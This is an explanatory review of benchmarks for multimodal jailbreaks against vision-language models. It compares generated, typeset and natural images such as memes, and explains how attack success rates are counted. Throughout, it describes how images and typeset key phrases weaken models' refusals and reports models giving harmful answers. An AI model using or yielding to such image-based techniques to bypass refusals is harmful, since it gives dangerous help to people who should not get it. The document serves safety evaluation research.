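# Synthetic and natural images in tests of multimodal jailbreaks

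## What the test images are and how attack success is counted

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to read scanned letters, explain error messages in screenshots or identify plants in photographs. Developers train the models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud. A multimodal jailbreak is an input that includes an image and gets a model to give harmful help it should refuse. To measure how often this happens, researchers send a model hundreds or thousands of harmful requests, most of them with an image, and count the harmful answers.

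Most of the images in these tests were made for the test. A *generated image* comes from a text-to-image model, usually a diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a picture that fits a written description. A *typeset image* consists of rendered text, usually plain letters on a blank background. A *natural image* is one that was already in circulation, such as a photograph, meme, screenshot or scanned document. The mix of images in a test can therefore differ from the mix that a deployed model receives, which is called distribution mismatch. Researchers disagree about how much this matters, because they disagree about how well the attack success rate on one kind of image predicts the rate on another. Some think that images made for the test are the right ones to use, some think that they hide weaknesses, and others think that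 they exaggerate them.

### Why an image can weaken a refusal

A typical vision-language model has three parts, which Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models*, set out in a survey of the field. An encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, a connector converts these into the form in which a language model represents words, and the language model writes the answer. For an image *i* and a text *t* the answer is

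y = M([W·E(i), t]),

where E is the encoder, W the connector and M the language model. The square brackets mean that M receives the converted image and the text as one sequence.

Developers usually give the language model its safety training on text alone, before they attach the image encoder. The model has learned to refuse a sentence that asks for something dangerous, but it may never have had to refuse the numbers that the encoder produces from a picture of the same thing. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a gap between meaning and safety, because the connector lets the language model understand images without extending the model's refusals to them.

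Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*, measured the effect with a matched comparison, a test that pairs the same request with several images that differ in only one respect. They wrote 750 harmful instructions with the help of GPT-4 and gave each to a model as text alone, with a blank image, and with an image from Google of the harmful thing. LLaVA-1.5, an open model, gave harmful answers to 26% of the instructions as text, 54% with the blank image and 68% with the Google image. For Google's Gemini Pro Vision, the figures were 0%, 23% and 31%.

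A blank image has no content, so the first increase cannot come from anything the picture shows. Only the second, smaller increase comes from content. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-4V hardly changed (4.8%, 3.9% and 7.2%), so image input does not by itself cause the weakness. Li and colleagues suspect the training that joins the parts, since it can overwrite what the language model had learned about refusing. Two versions of LLaVA-1.5 fit this account. With the Google images, the version in which developers had retrained every parameter reached 68% and the version with a lighter form of retraining reached 63%, though this difference is modest and comes from a single pair of models.

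### How MM-SafetyBench and FigStep make their images

Later work in this literature cites and reuses the test set from *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) more than any other. The set covers 13 scenarios from the usage policies of OpenAI and of Meta's Llama 2. Eight concern plain harms (illegal activity, hate speech, malware, physical harm, economic harm, fraud, pornography and privacy violation), two are political (lobbying and government decisions), and three concern professional advice on law, money and health.

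GPT-4 wrote the questions for each scenario. The team removed near-duplicates and any question that GPT-4 answered precisely, so the set leans towards questions that GPT-4 declined in 2023. This left 1,680 questions, with the number per scenario ranging from 44 on malware to 167 on financial advice.

From each question the team then took a key phrase, the few words that make it unsafe, and turned the phrase into three images:

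- a Stable Diffusion picture, 1,024 pixels square, drawn from the instruction "A photo of" followed by the phrase;
- a typeset image of the phrase in black on white;
- the two joined, with the picture on top and the text below.

Each of the 1,680 questions is paired with three images, which makes 5,040 pairs. In the last step, the team replaced the key phrase in each question with a reference to the image, so the model has to recover the phrase from the image.

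Any model that can read text in images can recover the phrase from a typeset image. A generated picture only suggests the phrase, and a model may see a man at a desk where the question meant a forger. The same reworded question accompanies both images and refers to a phrase shown in the image, although the Stable Diffusion picture contains no phrase. When generated pictures lead to fewer harmful answers than typeset ones, some of the difference may come from the model not understanding the question.

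The idea for the benchmark came from a pilot with natural images. Liu and colleagues put 300 harmful questions to LLaVA-1.5, with either a matching image from Google or an unrelated one from an existing training set. With unrelated images, the model gave harmful answers to about 5% of questions on illegal activity and 2% on hate speech. Matching images raised the rate considerably. The full benchmark replaced the Google images with custom-made ones.

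FigStep uses only typeset images. Gong and colleagues first built SafeBench, a set of 500 questions written by GPT-4, with 50 on each of ten topics from the same two companies' policies. They also made a 50-question version for quicker experiments. Each request appears as a few lines of black text on a white square 760 pixels wide, and the accompanying text prompt is neutral. This design tests whether a model's refusals extend to words that arrive through the image encoder. FigStep's images show the whole request, while the typeset images in MM-SafetyBench show a key phrase.

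### Where other test sets get their images

Later test sets borrowed heavily from these two. *JailBreakV* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) contains 28,000 image-text pairs, of which 8,000 use images made by the FigStep and MM-SafetyBench methods. The other 20,000 combine each of 5,000 text jailbreaks with a blank image, random noise, a photograph from ImageNet and a Stable Diffusion picture. These 20,000 pairs can be used to compare photographs with generated images, though the harmful request is entirely in the text. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) expanded the subject matter to 50 categories of risk and kept MM-SafetyBench's method: a language model writes the question, another step extracts the key word, and a diffusion model, in this case PixArt, draws "A photo of" it.

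Photographs are more common in sets that test safety more broadly. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Red Teaming Visual Language Models*, drew on public image collections for much of their RTVLM set, whose 5,200 items also test privacy, fairness and resistance to misleading pictures. Its 400 jailbreak items, however, are text that software rendered as images. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) introduced SIUO, which uses everyday pictures from social media, web searches and two photograph collections. Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *MSTS*, presented 400 prompts in 40 hazard categories that combine 200 images with short texts. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) used MSTS as its template because the pairs are "natural" and close to ordinary use. "Natural" here describes how image and text go together, so it does not establish where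 each picture came from.

| Test set | Origin of the images | Natural images | Reported measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench (Liu and colleagues) | Stable Diffusion, typeset, and both joined | Pilot only | Attack success rate, refusal rate |
| SafeBench with FigStep images (Gong and colleagues) | Typeset | None | Attack success rate, judged by hand |
| HADES (Li and colleagues) | Typeset text joined to diffusion pictures | Preliminary analysis only (Google) | Attack success rate, judged by a classifier |
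| JailBreakV-28K (Luo and colleagues) | Blank, noise, ImageNet, Stable Diffusion, typeset | 5,000 of 28,000 pairs | Share of answers that a classifier labels harmful |
| RTVLM (Li and colleagues) | Public collections, diffusion faces, software-rendered text | Yes, but not in the jailbreak items | Score out of 10 |
| SIUO (*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output*) | Social media, web search, Open Images, EgoShots | All | Share of safe answers |
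| MSTS (Röttger and colleagues) | "Natural" pairs, according to *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* | Origin of single pictures not settled by that description | Share of unsafe answers |
| OmniSafeBench-MM (Jia and colleagues) | PixArt | None in the base set | Harm, fit to the request, level of detail |

Memes, which hardly figure in these sets, have a benchmark of their own in MemeSafetyBench.

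The type of request varies with the origin of the images. Requests in the sets made of generated and typeset images are mostly for something plainly forbidden. In SIUO, the picture and the text are each harmless alone but dangerous together, as when a view down from a rooftop accompanies a request for encouragement to explore new worlds. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) likewise describes MSTS as a test in which the harmful intent is clear only from the image and text together. A model can fail such a test without any jailbreak because it does not detect the risk.

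On SIUO, human judges rated 53% of GPT-4V's answers safe, leaving 47% unsafe. The model gave harmful answers to only 7% of the 750 instructions with Google images. Both tests used natural images, so the gap must come from the requests and the judges. Attributing the whole difference between SIUO and MM-SafetyBench results to photographs would be the same mistake, though harder to notice.

Photographs are scarce partly because turning them into test cases takes a lot of work. For one part of SIUO, the team sampled 2,000 images and had GPT-4o propose questions, but only 102 usable cases remained after automatic checks and human review. A diffusion model, by contrast, can generate an image for any key phrase on demand.

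### Three rates and what they count

The attack success rate is the share of test inputs that draw a harmful answer, as decided by a judge. For N inputs with answers y₁ to y_N,

attack success rate = (1/N) · Σ J(yₙ),

where the judge J gives 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. The harmful response rate is the share of answers that a safety classifier labels harmful, whether or not they complete the task. The refusal rate is the share of test inputs that the model declines.

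Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests with images. It declines 50. In 20 cases it misreads the image and gives a harmless, irrelevant answer. The other 30 answers contain harmful material, but only 18 give the help requested. The refusal rate is 50%. A classifier that detects harmful content gives a harmful response rate of 30%. A judge who counts only answers that give the requested help reports an attack success rate of 18%.

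The 20 misreadings count as safe under the first two rates, although the model never recognised a danger. MSTS calls such answers "safe by accident". Liu and colleagues added the refusal rate to MM-SafetyBench to expose them, and found that one model, IDEFICS, stayed safe largely by producing irrelevant text. Gong and colleagues found the same problem with CogVLM, which often answered text-only questions by saying that the image contained no information. Accidental safety depends on how legible the image is, so replacing typeset text with an ambiguous picture can lower the attack success rate without changing the model's willingness to help.

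Papers also use "attack success rate" for different counts. Luo and colleagues judge answers with Llama Guard, a classifier that marks them as harmful or not, so their figure is close to a harmful response rate. In *IDEATOR* (2024), the paper behind the test set VLJailbreakBench, human reviewers count an answer only if it is relevant and actionable. Gong and colleagues also judge by hand, but they try each FigStep input five times and record a success if any try works. If each try had an independent 20% chance of success, this rule would raise the chance of a recorded success to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

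In MM-SafetyBench the definition of harm itself varies by scenario. An answer on law, money or health counts as unsafe if it lacks a disclaimer and a risk warning, and an answer on politics counts as unsafe if it expresses an opinion. These five scenarios hold 708 of the 1,680 questions, and the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model failed 79% to 95% of them with no image at all. They lift every average and flatten the differences between image types:

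| LLaVA-1.5-7B, unsafe answers | No image | Stable Diffusion | Typeset | Both joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 13 scenarios, from Liu and colleagues | 41% | 45% | 72% | 72% |
| Mean of the eight plain harms, calculated from the same results | 11% | 16% | 55% | 56% |

When only the plain harms are counted, typeset images make the attack success rate about five times as high, while the published average less than doubles. Stable Diffusion images add little to either figure.

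MM-SafetyBench is still a standard benchmark. In *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker*, Cui, Pang and colleagues (2026) used its 1,680 questions to compare attack methods, and ran the benchmark's own inputs on recent models as a baseline. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10.06% of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro Preview to 3.69%. Compared with LLaVA-1.5's 72%, these figures suggest that newer models resist the original images far better, but the answers were also judged differently. Cui and colleagues had a model grade each answer from 1 to 5 for harm and counted only grades of 4 and above. On financial and health advice, LLaVA-1.5 failed every question with the joined images, while both newer models scored zero. Much of that difference could be because the judge no longer penalises a missing disclaimer.

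The 3.69% figure might or might not be the same for the memes and screenshots that users send. If it shifted equally for every model, the benchmark would still rank models correctly but would misstate the risk of each. To find out, a test has to change only the image and keep the requests, the judge and the number of tries the same.

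## The case for generated and typeset images

A test that changes only the image needs pictures that differ in a single feature. Such pictures are rare on the web, but researchers can make them. Researchers who do so also cite legal and privacy concerns, the risk that a model has already seen a web photograph, and the fact that adversaries can use the same generators.

### Changing one feature at a time

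MM-SafetyBench, in which Liu and colleagues showed the same key phrase as a picture and as text, is an early case. An editing model allows finer control. An unsafe photograph has many features, and the label "unsafe" does not identify the one that matters. Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025), in *SafetyPairs*, isolated that feature by editing it out:

1. They took unsafe images from an existing collection, LlavaGuard, along with the written safety policy that each image violates and a short explanation of why.
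2. GPT-4o wrote an instruction to remove the unsafe element, such as a weapon, and leave everything else alone.
3. FLUX.1 Kontext, an image-editing model, made four versions of the edit.
4. GPT-4o answered about five yes-or-no questions on each version, some about details that should have changed and some about details that should not. A single wrong answer ruled the version out. If no version passed, the team tried another instruction, up to three in all.
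5. The researchers checked the remaining images themselves.

The automatic check rejected 72% of the edits and the researchers rejected 23% of the rest, so about one edit in five was usable. This left 1,510 pairs, each with an unsafe original and a safe edit.

Eight vision-language models then received a policy and one image at a time, and had to decide whether the image was safe. All eight did worse on the pairs than on ordinary LlavaGuard images. The paper reports a drop in accuracy of about 5 percentage points, but the drops in its results average 3.3. GPT-4o fell from 68.1% to 63.1%, and LLaVA-1.5 barely changed (67.3% to 67.1%), compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

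The effect is modest, but the pairs help explain the errors. A model that gives both images the same label has not responded to the feature that separates them, and the most common error was to call both safe. Helbling and colleagues traced part of this to the image encoder in LLaVA-1.5. The model mislabelled the images more often when the encoder represented them more similarly.

In this design, the unsafe image is always the original and the safe one is always the edit, so traces of editing could reveal which is which. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026), a test of image-editing systems, avoids this problem by using 30 safe and 30 unsafe images in each of 11 categories, with half of each group made by people and half by AI systems. The team also chose images with extreme moderation scores so that the labels would be beyond dispute. This makes the comparison clean but leaves out the borderline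 images that a deployed system has to handle.

SafetyPairs also measures whether a model recognises an unsafe image, which is different from whether it refuses a harmful request, because a model can recognise a weapon and still explain how to build it.

Helbling and colleagues warn that entirely synthetic sets risk "not covering the same image distribution as real-world unsafe examples". Their own pairs start from images found on the internet, and they say the main limit on making more is the supply of such images.

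### Images that are illegal, private or under copyright

Possessing some harmful images is a crime. Lord Hanson, a minister at the UK Home Office, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that the law prevented companies from testing whether an AI system could produce child sexual abuse material, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images, or exposed them to serious legal risk if they tried. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes a similar problem in the United States. Some states, such as Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing from their possession laws, but those exemptions don't protect testers from stricter federal law.

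Both accounts concern what a model can produce, but a test of a vision-language model uses images as input. The legal obstacle is therefore possessing the images, and generating them does not remove it. According to a UK government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), it is already illegal to create or possess abuse images made by AI. The Act also introduces possession offences for several kinds of pornography from 6 November 2026. The law firm PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that these offences cover generated images that a reasonable person would take to show a real person. Ministers can now create a defence for authorised testers. Without one, researchers in the UK have to leave abuse images out of a test set, whether or not they are photographs.

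The argument from privacy and copyright is stronger. *VETO* (2026), a study of how to protect images from AI editing, used only generated source images because its team wanted "greater control over the depicted subjects and scenes" and fewer concerns about privacy, identity and copyright. Its defamation tests needed realistic people, and using a real face would have involved a real person in the harm being studied. *CompoSET* (2026), which tests how well models understand the make-up of a scene, also has people in 32 of its 80 scenes, none of them real. However, invented faces cannot be used to test how a model treats someone it recognises.

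Harmful images also affect the people who label them. An ethics board approved the work for *Malicious Image Analysis via Vision-Language Segmentation Fusion* (2025) on condition that annotators saw no illegal material. The team did all the labelling itself to spare outsiders, and accepted that this could bias the labels. Generating the images would not have removed this burden, because someone still has to check a generated picture of violence.

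### Photographs that a model has already seen

Developers train vision-language models on huge numbers of web images, so a photograph from the web may already be in the tested model's training data. *VLBiasBench* (2024), a test of social bias, uses generated images for this reason and calls them "a viable means to avoid data leakage issues".

Test material does leak into training data, though the amount varies. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024) found that at least 6.6% of the questions in MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images, used images from common training sets, and in 2.2% the question was also the same or very similar. Xu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, found signs of contamination in some medical test sets that had been free to download for years, but also that two of four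 detection methods were unreliable on their own. *FineVision* (2025) searched its large public training set for images resembling those in 66 test sets. It flagged the matches but released the training set unchanged, because a close resemblance does not prove contamination.

These findings apply only loosely to jailbreaks. A model can memorise the right answer to a mathematics question about a picture, but the harmful request in a jailbreak test is usually new, and having seen the photograph before wouldn't obviously help the model to refuse. The greater danger is that a developer trains a model to refuse the test items themselves, which can also happen with generated images as soon as somebody publishes them. MM-SafetyBench dates from 2023, so developers have had time to train on its images.

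Photographs can be new too. *Clean Evaluations on Contaminated Visual Language Models* (2024) used images newly released on the internet. Recent images protect a test from contamination whether they are photographed or generated, but a generator makes it easier to replace them for every new round.

### An image for every request

Even new photographs show only what somebody chose to photograph. The images in VLGuard, the safety dataset from *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024), come from existing collections of hateful memes, private photographs, harmful objects and misleading advertisements. The dataset covers nine subcategories of harm, but the images earlier teams had gathered limit what it can test within them.

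A much larger search can widen the range of natural images, but researchers still find generated ones useful for filling out a set. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) collected more than 200 million photographs from the internet, filtered them against a list of 55 subcategories, and still added images from seven diffusion models. *SafeVision* (2025), which concerns filters for unsafe images, sought both kinds in each of 15 categories and ended up with 650 real images and 2,213 generated ones.

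Typeset text is even easier to adapt. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) translated the phrases in MM-SafetyBench into 12 languages and rendered them again as images. Doing the same with photographs of signs or letters would require finding a matching photograph in every language.

VLJailbreakBench, the test set from *IDEATOR*, shows how much of the work of building one can be automated. Google's Gemini wrote 20 requests for each of 46 subcategories of harm, such as phishing, forged documents and false health advice. Two other models removed the harmless requests, which left 916. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a newer model than the one used for MM-SafetyBench, made the images. Each request has one image-text pair in a base set and up to three in a harder challenge set, for a total of 3,654 pairs.

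### Stress tests and failure in use

The team tested 11 models on both sets in February 2025. The average attack success rate ranged from 1.09% to 53.38% on the base set and from 19.65% to 72.21% on the challenge set. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, one of the 11, also judged the answers.

| Attack success rate on VLJailbreakBench | Base set | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.09% | 19.65% |
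| Llama 3.2 90B Vision | 7.97% | 47.95% |
| GPT-4o | 8.52% | 46.31% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.85% | 72.21% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.38% | 66.84% |

These rates depend heavily on how the team chose the pairs. It kept a pair for the base set only if it had already drawn a harmful answer from LLaVA-1.5, and for the challenge set only if it had drawn one from GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini has the highest rate of all 11 models on the challenge set but ties for seventh on the base set. *IDEATOR* calls its high rate "somewhat expected" because of this selection.

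A test that selects inputs because they are likely to cause failure is a *stress test*. For a tested model M and a model V used for selection, it measures

P(M fails | V fails),

the probability that M fails on an input that has already defeated V. An estimate of failure in use needs the probability that M fails on an input that people actually send.

A model's attack success rate on the image-text pairs researchers keep can be very different from its rate on all the pairs they prepare. Suppose researchers prepare 1,000 pairs and keep only the 100 on which model V fails. Model M fails on 20 of those 100 and on 10 of the other 900, so its attack success rate is 20% on the pairs they keep but 3% on all the pairs. Even the 3% applies only to inputs written to cause harm, and most user inputs are not written for that purpose.

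*IDEATOR* describes Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 19.65% success rate as about one in every six attempts, but it is closer to one in five. The rate covers only attempts that had already worked on GPT-4o mini, so it doesn't show that a fifth of users' harmful requests with images succeeded in 2025.

A stress test is still the right tool for some purposes. An adversary can try several images and keep the one that works, so a developer needs to know whether such an image exists, even if few people would ever send it. Image generators are easy to obtain, and a typeset image takes only a text editor. If a generated image jailbreaks a model in a test, an adversary can make a similar one, so the weakness is real even if no photograph has the same effect.

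Adversaries can generate images, but that does not show that they usually do. The same UK factsheet reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that traces child abuse images online, assessed more than 15,000 AI-generated images and videos in 2024 and 2025. Offenders clearly use generators, but these images were the product of the crime, and the count does not measure what people give vision-language models to get harmful answers. Someone who wants help forging a letter may simply photograph a real one. To turn a stress test into an estimate of risk, researchers would need data on what users and adversaries upload.

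## The case that generated images hide weaknesses

A test made of generated and typeset images could miss failures that happen in use if people mostly upload other kinds of image. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?*, argue that most tests have this problem. They say generated, typeset and deliberately distorted images are "rarely, if ever, encountered by typical users", so the weaknesses researchers find with them, and the defences that work against them, may not carry over to ordinary images. They built MemeSafetyBench from memes because people share memes all the time and a meme can look harmless while implying something harmful.

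The argument depends both on which images people send and on whether models fail more often on those images. If people rarely sent typeset images but models failed on them as often as on memes, a typeset test would still give the right rate. Lee and colleagues measured failure rates, but they rely on the popularity of memes online to show what people send. That is weak evidence, because someone who shares memes with friends may upload mainly homework and error messages to a model. The term "typical users" also leaves out the adversaries a stress test is designed for.

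Generated images can also hide a weakness by being unclear. *Dressed in Authority* (2026), which introduces NatureMMJail, a set of 2,500 natural image-text pairs, reports that 70.2% of the generated images it analyzed were too ambiguous to express the intended harm. A model that misreads such an image can look safe by accident. Natural images are one remedy, but clearer generated images would also work.

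### How Lee and colleagues built MemeSafetyBench

MemeSafetyBench contains 50,430 meme-request pairs, of which 46,599 are harmful. The memes come from nine public datasets. Researchers built several of these datasets to study hateful, offensive or misogynous memes, so the memes are not a random sample of what people share.

The requests came from the memes. GPT-4o mini first decided whether a meme could violate a content policy, assigned it to one of ten categories of harm and listed five keywords. GPT-4o then looked at the meme and wrote a request for each task in that category. For a meme about International Women's Day, for example, it wrote a request for a story that uses humour to reinforce stereotypes. Its instructions were to build on the meme's meaning without mentioning the meme, so each request also makes sense as text alone. Finally, GPT-4o checked that every request matched its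 task, and the team removed near-duplicates.

GPT-4o usually refuses to write harmful requests, so Lee and colleagues had it write them as part of a role-play. They acknowledge that these requests may differ from what malicious people write. MemeSafetyBench's images are natural, but its requests are as artificial as those in MM-SafetyBench.

WildGuard, an open safety classifier, labelled whether each answer was harmful and whether it was a refusal. GPT-4o mini judged whether each answer completed the task. One human annotator checked 390 of the completion judgements and agreed with 93% of them. That check did not cover WildGuard's labels, on which the comparison of image types depends.

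Lee and colleagues tested 14 open models with 1 to 38 billion parameters on the requests, with and without the memes. All 14 models gave harmful answers more often with the memes. The harmful response rate rose from 31% to 75% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 1.9% to 8.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the most resistant model.

These increases don't show that memes are worse than other images. In *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*, even a blank image doubled LLaVA-1.5's rate, and MemeSafetyBench has no blank-image condition. The text also changed, because the prompt used with a meme included an instruction to answer "based on the context of a given meme".

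Many of the harmful answers did not do what the request asked. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave harmful answers to 70% of the requests with memes but completed the task in only 17% of cases. Memes could also make a model worse at harmless tasks. LLaVA-1.5-7B completed 81% of the harmless requests without a meme and 57% with one. Memes still raised its completion rate on harmful requests from 32% to 46%, presumably because its refusal rate fell from 56% to 10%.

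### Memes compared with generated and typeset images

Lee and colleagues tested whether memes have a stronger effect than the usual test images. They gave 514 of their requests to five of the models under five conditions: with no image, with the meme, and with each of the three image types from MM-SafetyBench.

| Harmful response rate, single turn | No image | Typeset | Generated | Generated plus text | Meme |
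|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.6% | 63.2% | 64.2% | 69.7% | 73.9% |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 34.2% | 35.4% | 32.5% | 38.1% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26.5% | 45.9% | 59.5% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 50.2% | 65.4% | 67.5% | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 15.6% | 31.5% | 32.1% | 36.4% | 45.1% |
| Published average | 31.6% | 48.3% | 51.2% | 54.2% | 59.0% |

The published average for no image seems to be an error, since the five rows above it average 33.6%. The other averages match their rows. Refusal rates follow the same order in reverse. They are 54.6% with no image, 39.7% with typeset images, 33.2% with generated images, 31.3% with generated images plus text, and 26.3% with memes.

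Memes have the highest average, as the argument from realism predicts, but most of the increase also appeared with generated images. Going from no image to a generated image plus text raised the average by 20.6 percentage points, and switching to a meme added another 4.8. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rate was 60.12% in both image conditions. A developer who had tested these five models only with generated images plus text would have underestimated the rate for memes, but would not have mistaken an unsafe model for a safe one.

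Lee and colleagues ran each condition once and give no error bars. A rough calculation shows how much of the gap could be chance. For two rates near 50%, each measured on 514 independent answers, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 514) ≈ 0.031,

or about 3 percentage points, so a gap for one model has to exceed about 6 points to stand out. The gap between memes and generated images plus text was 8.8 points for InternVL2.5-8B and 6.6 for InternVL2.5-4B. For the other three models it was 4.3, 4.1 and zero. The clearest evidence for memes therefore comes from two models of the same family. Since every condition used the same requests, an analysis request by request might detect smaller gaps.

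The 514 requests are also not typical of the whole set. With no image, InternVL2.5-4B gave harmful answers to 18% of all harmful requests in MemeSafetyBench but to 34% of the 514. This 17-point difference comes from the selection of requests alone and is larger than the 11 points the memes added for the same model.

### Requests written to fit the meme

In this comparison, each request came with the meme that had inspired it, while the MM-SafetyBench images were drawn at random. Lee and colleagues used only categories that match a scenario in MM-SafetyBench, so a random image shared at most the general topic of the request. The memes therefore differed from the other images in relevance as well as origin. The experiment did not include generated pictures made for each request, which might have done as well as the memes, or memes taken from different requests, which might have done worse.

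Also, the text in Lee and colleagues' comparison contained the whole request, whereas in MM-SafetyBench the image supplies a key phrase missing from the text. The 48.3% for typeset images therefore does not estimate how these models would do on MM-SafetyBench, and the 59.0% for memes does not show that results on that benchmark are too low.

Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, tested the effect of relevance more directly. They kept the wording of 313 harmful requests and the set of generated scenes the same, but swapped the scenes between requests so that they no longer matched. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the swap lowered the attack success rate by 11.9 percentage points, more than twice the average gap between memes and generated images plus text.

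The swap had no significant effect on the other four models in the main test, though the experiment could detect only effects of about 6 to 10 points or more. The scenes were also parts of composite images from an existing attack, so it would be wrong to subtract the 11.9 points from the results for memes. The experiment does show that relevance alone can produce a gap as large as the one Lee and colleagues found, at least on one model.

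The memes' relevance to the requests could also have lowered their success rate. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that mismatched images can make jailbreaks more successful. For one of its baselines, the team wrote each request on unrelated meme templates with high, medium and low similarity to the requests. If mismatched images do raise the success rate, the random images in Lee and colleagues' comparison had an advantage, and memes have a larger effect than the table suggests.

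Captions complicate the comparison further. Memes often combine a picture with words, so their closest counterpart in MM-SafetyBench is the generated image plus text, which is also the image type whose average is closest to that of the memes. But a meme's caption can be a complete joke or insult, while the MM-SafetyBench image contains only a key phrase. To separate the effect of the picture from that of the words, researchers would have to test the same memes without their captions.

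### When the model describes the image first

Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison as a short conversation, in which the model described the image before it received the request. The memes' lead almost disappeared:

| Average harmful response rate | Typeset | Generated | Generated plus text | Meme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and image together | 48.3% | 51.2% | 54.2% | 59.0% |
| Request after a description | 45.3% | 39.8% | 46.5% | 47.0% |

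The remaining gap between memes and generated images plus text is half a percentage point, or about three requests out of 514 per model. The order also varied between models. Memes had the lowest rate of the four image types for LLaVA-1.6-7B, and a lower rate than both typeset images and generated images plus text for Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

Lee and colleagues suggest that memes weaken refusals because their harmful meaning is implicit and hard to interpret. The conversations partly fit this explanation. A description puts a picture's content into words, and models have had more training in refusing harmful text. The description lowered the rate by 12 points for memes and 11 for generated pictures, but by only 3 for typeset images, which already consist of words. However, the wording of the request prompt also changed between the two settings. The effect also doesn't depend on a meme's subtlety,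 since the drop was almost as large for generated pictures.

The result weakens the argument from realism, because people often talk to a model about an image before they ask it for something. Memes stand out clearly only when the user sends the request together with the image, and Lee and colleagues have no data on how often that happens.

### Hateful memes and harmless requests

Ma, Shen and colleagues (2025) provide separate evidence in *From Meme to Threat* that open models can fail on natural images without an elaborate attack. They collected 39 hateful memes, 34 of them from the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that tracks hate groups and symbols, and asked four models to create hate speech, a joke or a slogan based on each meme.

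With these plain prompts, about 40% of the answers to the hate speech request scored above 0.7 for toxicity on Google's Perspective API, which rates how abusive a text is. For jokes and slogans, the share was close to 10%, and the models refused none of these requests. A request for a joke is harmless in itself, so the hateful content had to come from the meme. Tests such as MemeSafetyBench, where the text already states the harmful task, don't measure this failure.

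Ma and colleagues also found that models sometimes mistook hateful memes for light-hearted humour. A model that makes this mistake should be less likely to refuse, which would support Lee and colleagues' explanation. In other cases a model did not recognise the meme. One model described a symbol associated with the mass murderer Dylann Roof as a shield with a white onion, but gave a better answer when given the meme's name. Recognising such a symbol requires knowing where people have used it, which a generic picture of "hate" would not test.

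The study did not include generated or typeset images, so it cannot show that memes are worse than either. Its four models, versions of LLaVA and ShareGPT4V with 7 and 13 billion parameters, were already old when it appeared. The larger versions refused about 27% of the plain requests for hate speech, while the smaller ones refused 5% and 11%. The larger versions also seldom wrote anything scoring above 0.7.

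### Other natural images and newer models

Even if memes expose more failures than generated images, other natural images may not. Lee and colleagues say their findings might not extend to personal photographs, scanned documents or screenshots. A scanned letter usually has no joke or hidden meaning, so if memes weaken refusals through implicit meaning, the letter should weaken them less. Their memes also come mostly from English-speaking internet culture, and the researchers expect any fixed collection to become less representative as meme formats change.

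The mix of requests also limits the evidence. Hate speech and toxic language make up 64% of the harmful requests in MemeSafetyBench. Only 207 requests concern fraud and other illegal activities, and 87 concern private information. Someone might well upload a photographed letter or identity card with a request in these areas, and a set of memes provides little evidence about such requests.

*Self-adaptive Dataset Construction for Real-World Multimodal Safety Scenarios* (2025) criticises the reliance on synthetic data and describes a method that starts with real-world images and identifies the risks they involve. Current models struggled to recognise the risks in the resulting test set. This is consistent with the concern that generated images hide weaknesses, but natural images alone can't show that generated ones would have hidden the same failures, because there is no comparison between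 the two.

Other researchers still prefer generated images, even for things that people would normally photograph. *MMJailBench* (2026) uses generated images of identity credentials, authorisation documents, dangers, workplaces and roles. Generating them let the researchers change what the image shows while keeping the harmful intent and the style of the request the same, which Lee and colleagues' random pairing did not do.

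None of these later sets repeats the comparison between memes and MM-SafetyBench images on newer models, where it would be most useful. In Chen and colleagues' baseline tests, FigStep's typeset images had attack success rates of 0% for GPT-4o, 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 13% for Qwen3-VL-8B. A rate near zero could mean that a model refuses harmful requests whatever image comes with them, or that its developer trained it to refuse this well-known format. Testing the same requests with memes would help to show which explanation is right, but the five models in Lee and colleagues' comparison have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and all of them often failed on typeset images too.

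## The case that generated images exaggerate weaknesses

In Lee and colleagues' main comparison, memes drew more harmful answers than generated images did. But on two other test sets, models failed less often with pictures from the web than with generated ones. If the same holds for the images people upload, a benchmark made of generated images makes a model look less safe than it would be in use.

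The evidence comes from MIS, a test with two images per request, and from NatureMMJail, the set of web images in *Dressed in Authority*. Only the MIS team says outright that synthetic images make jailbreaks easier.

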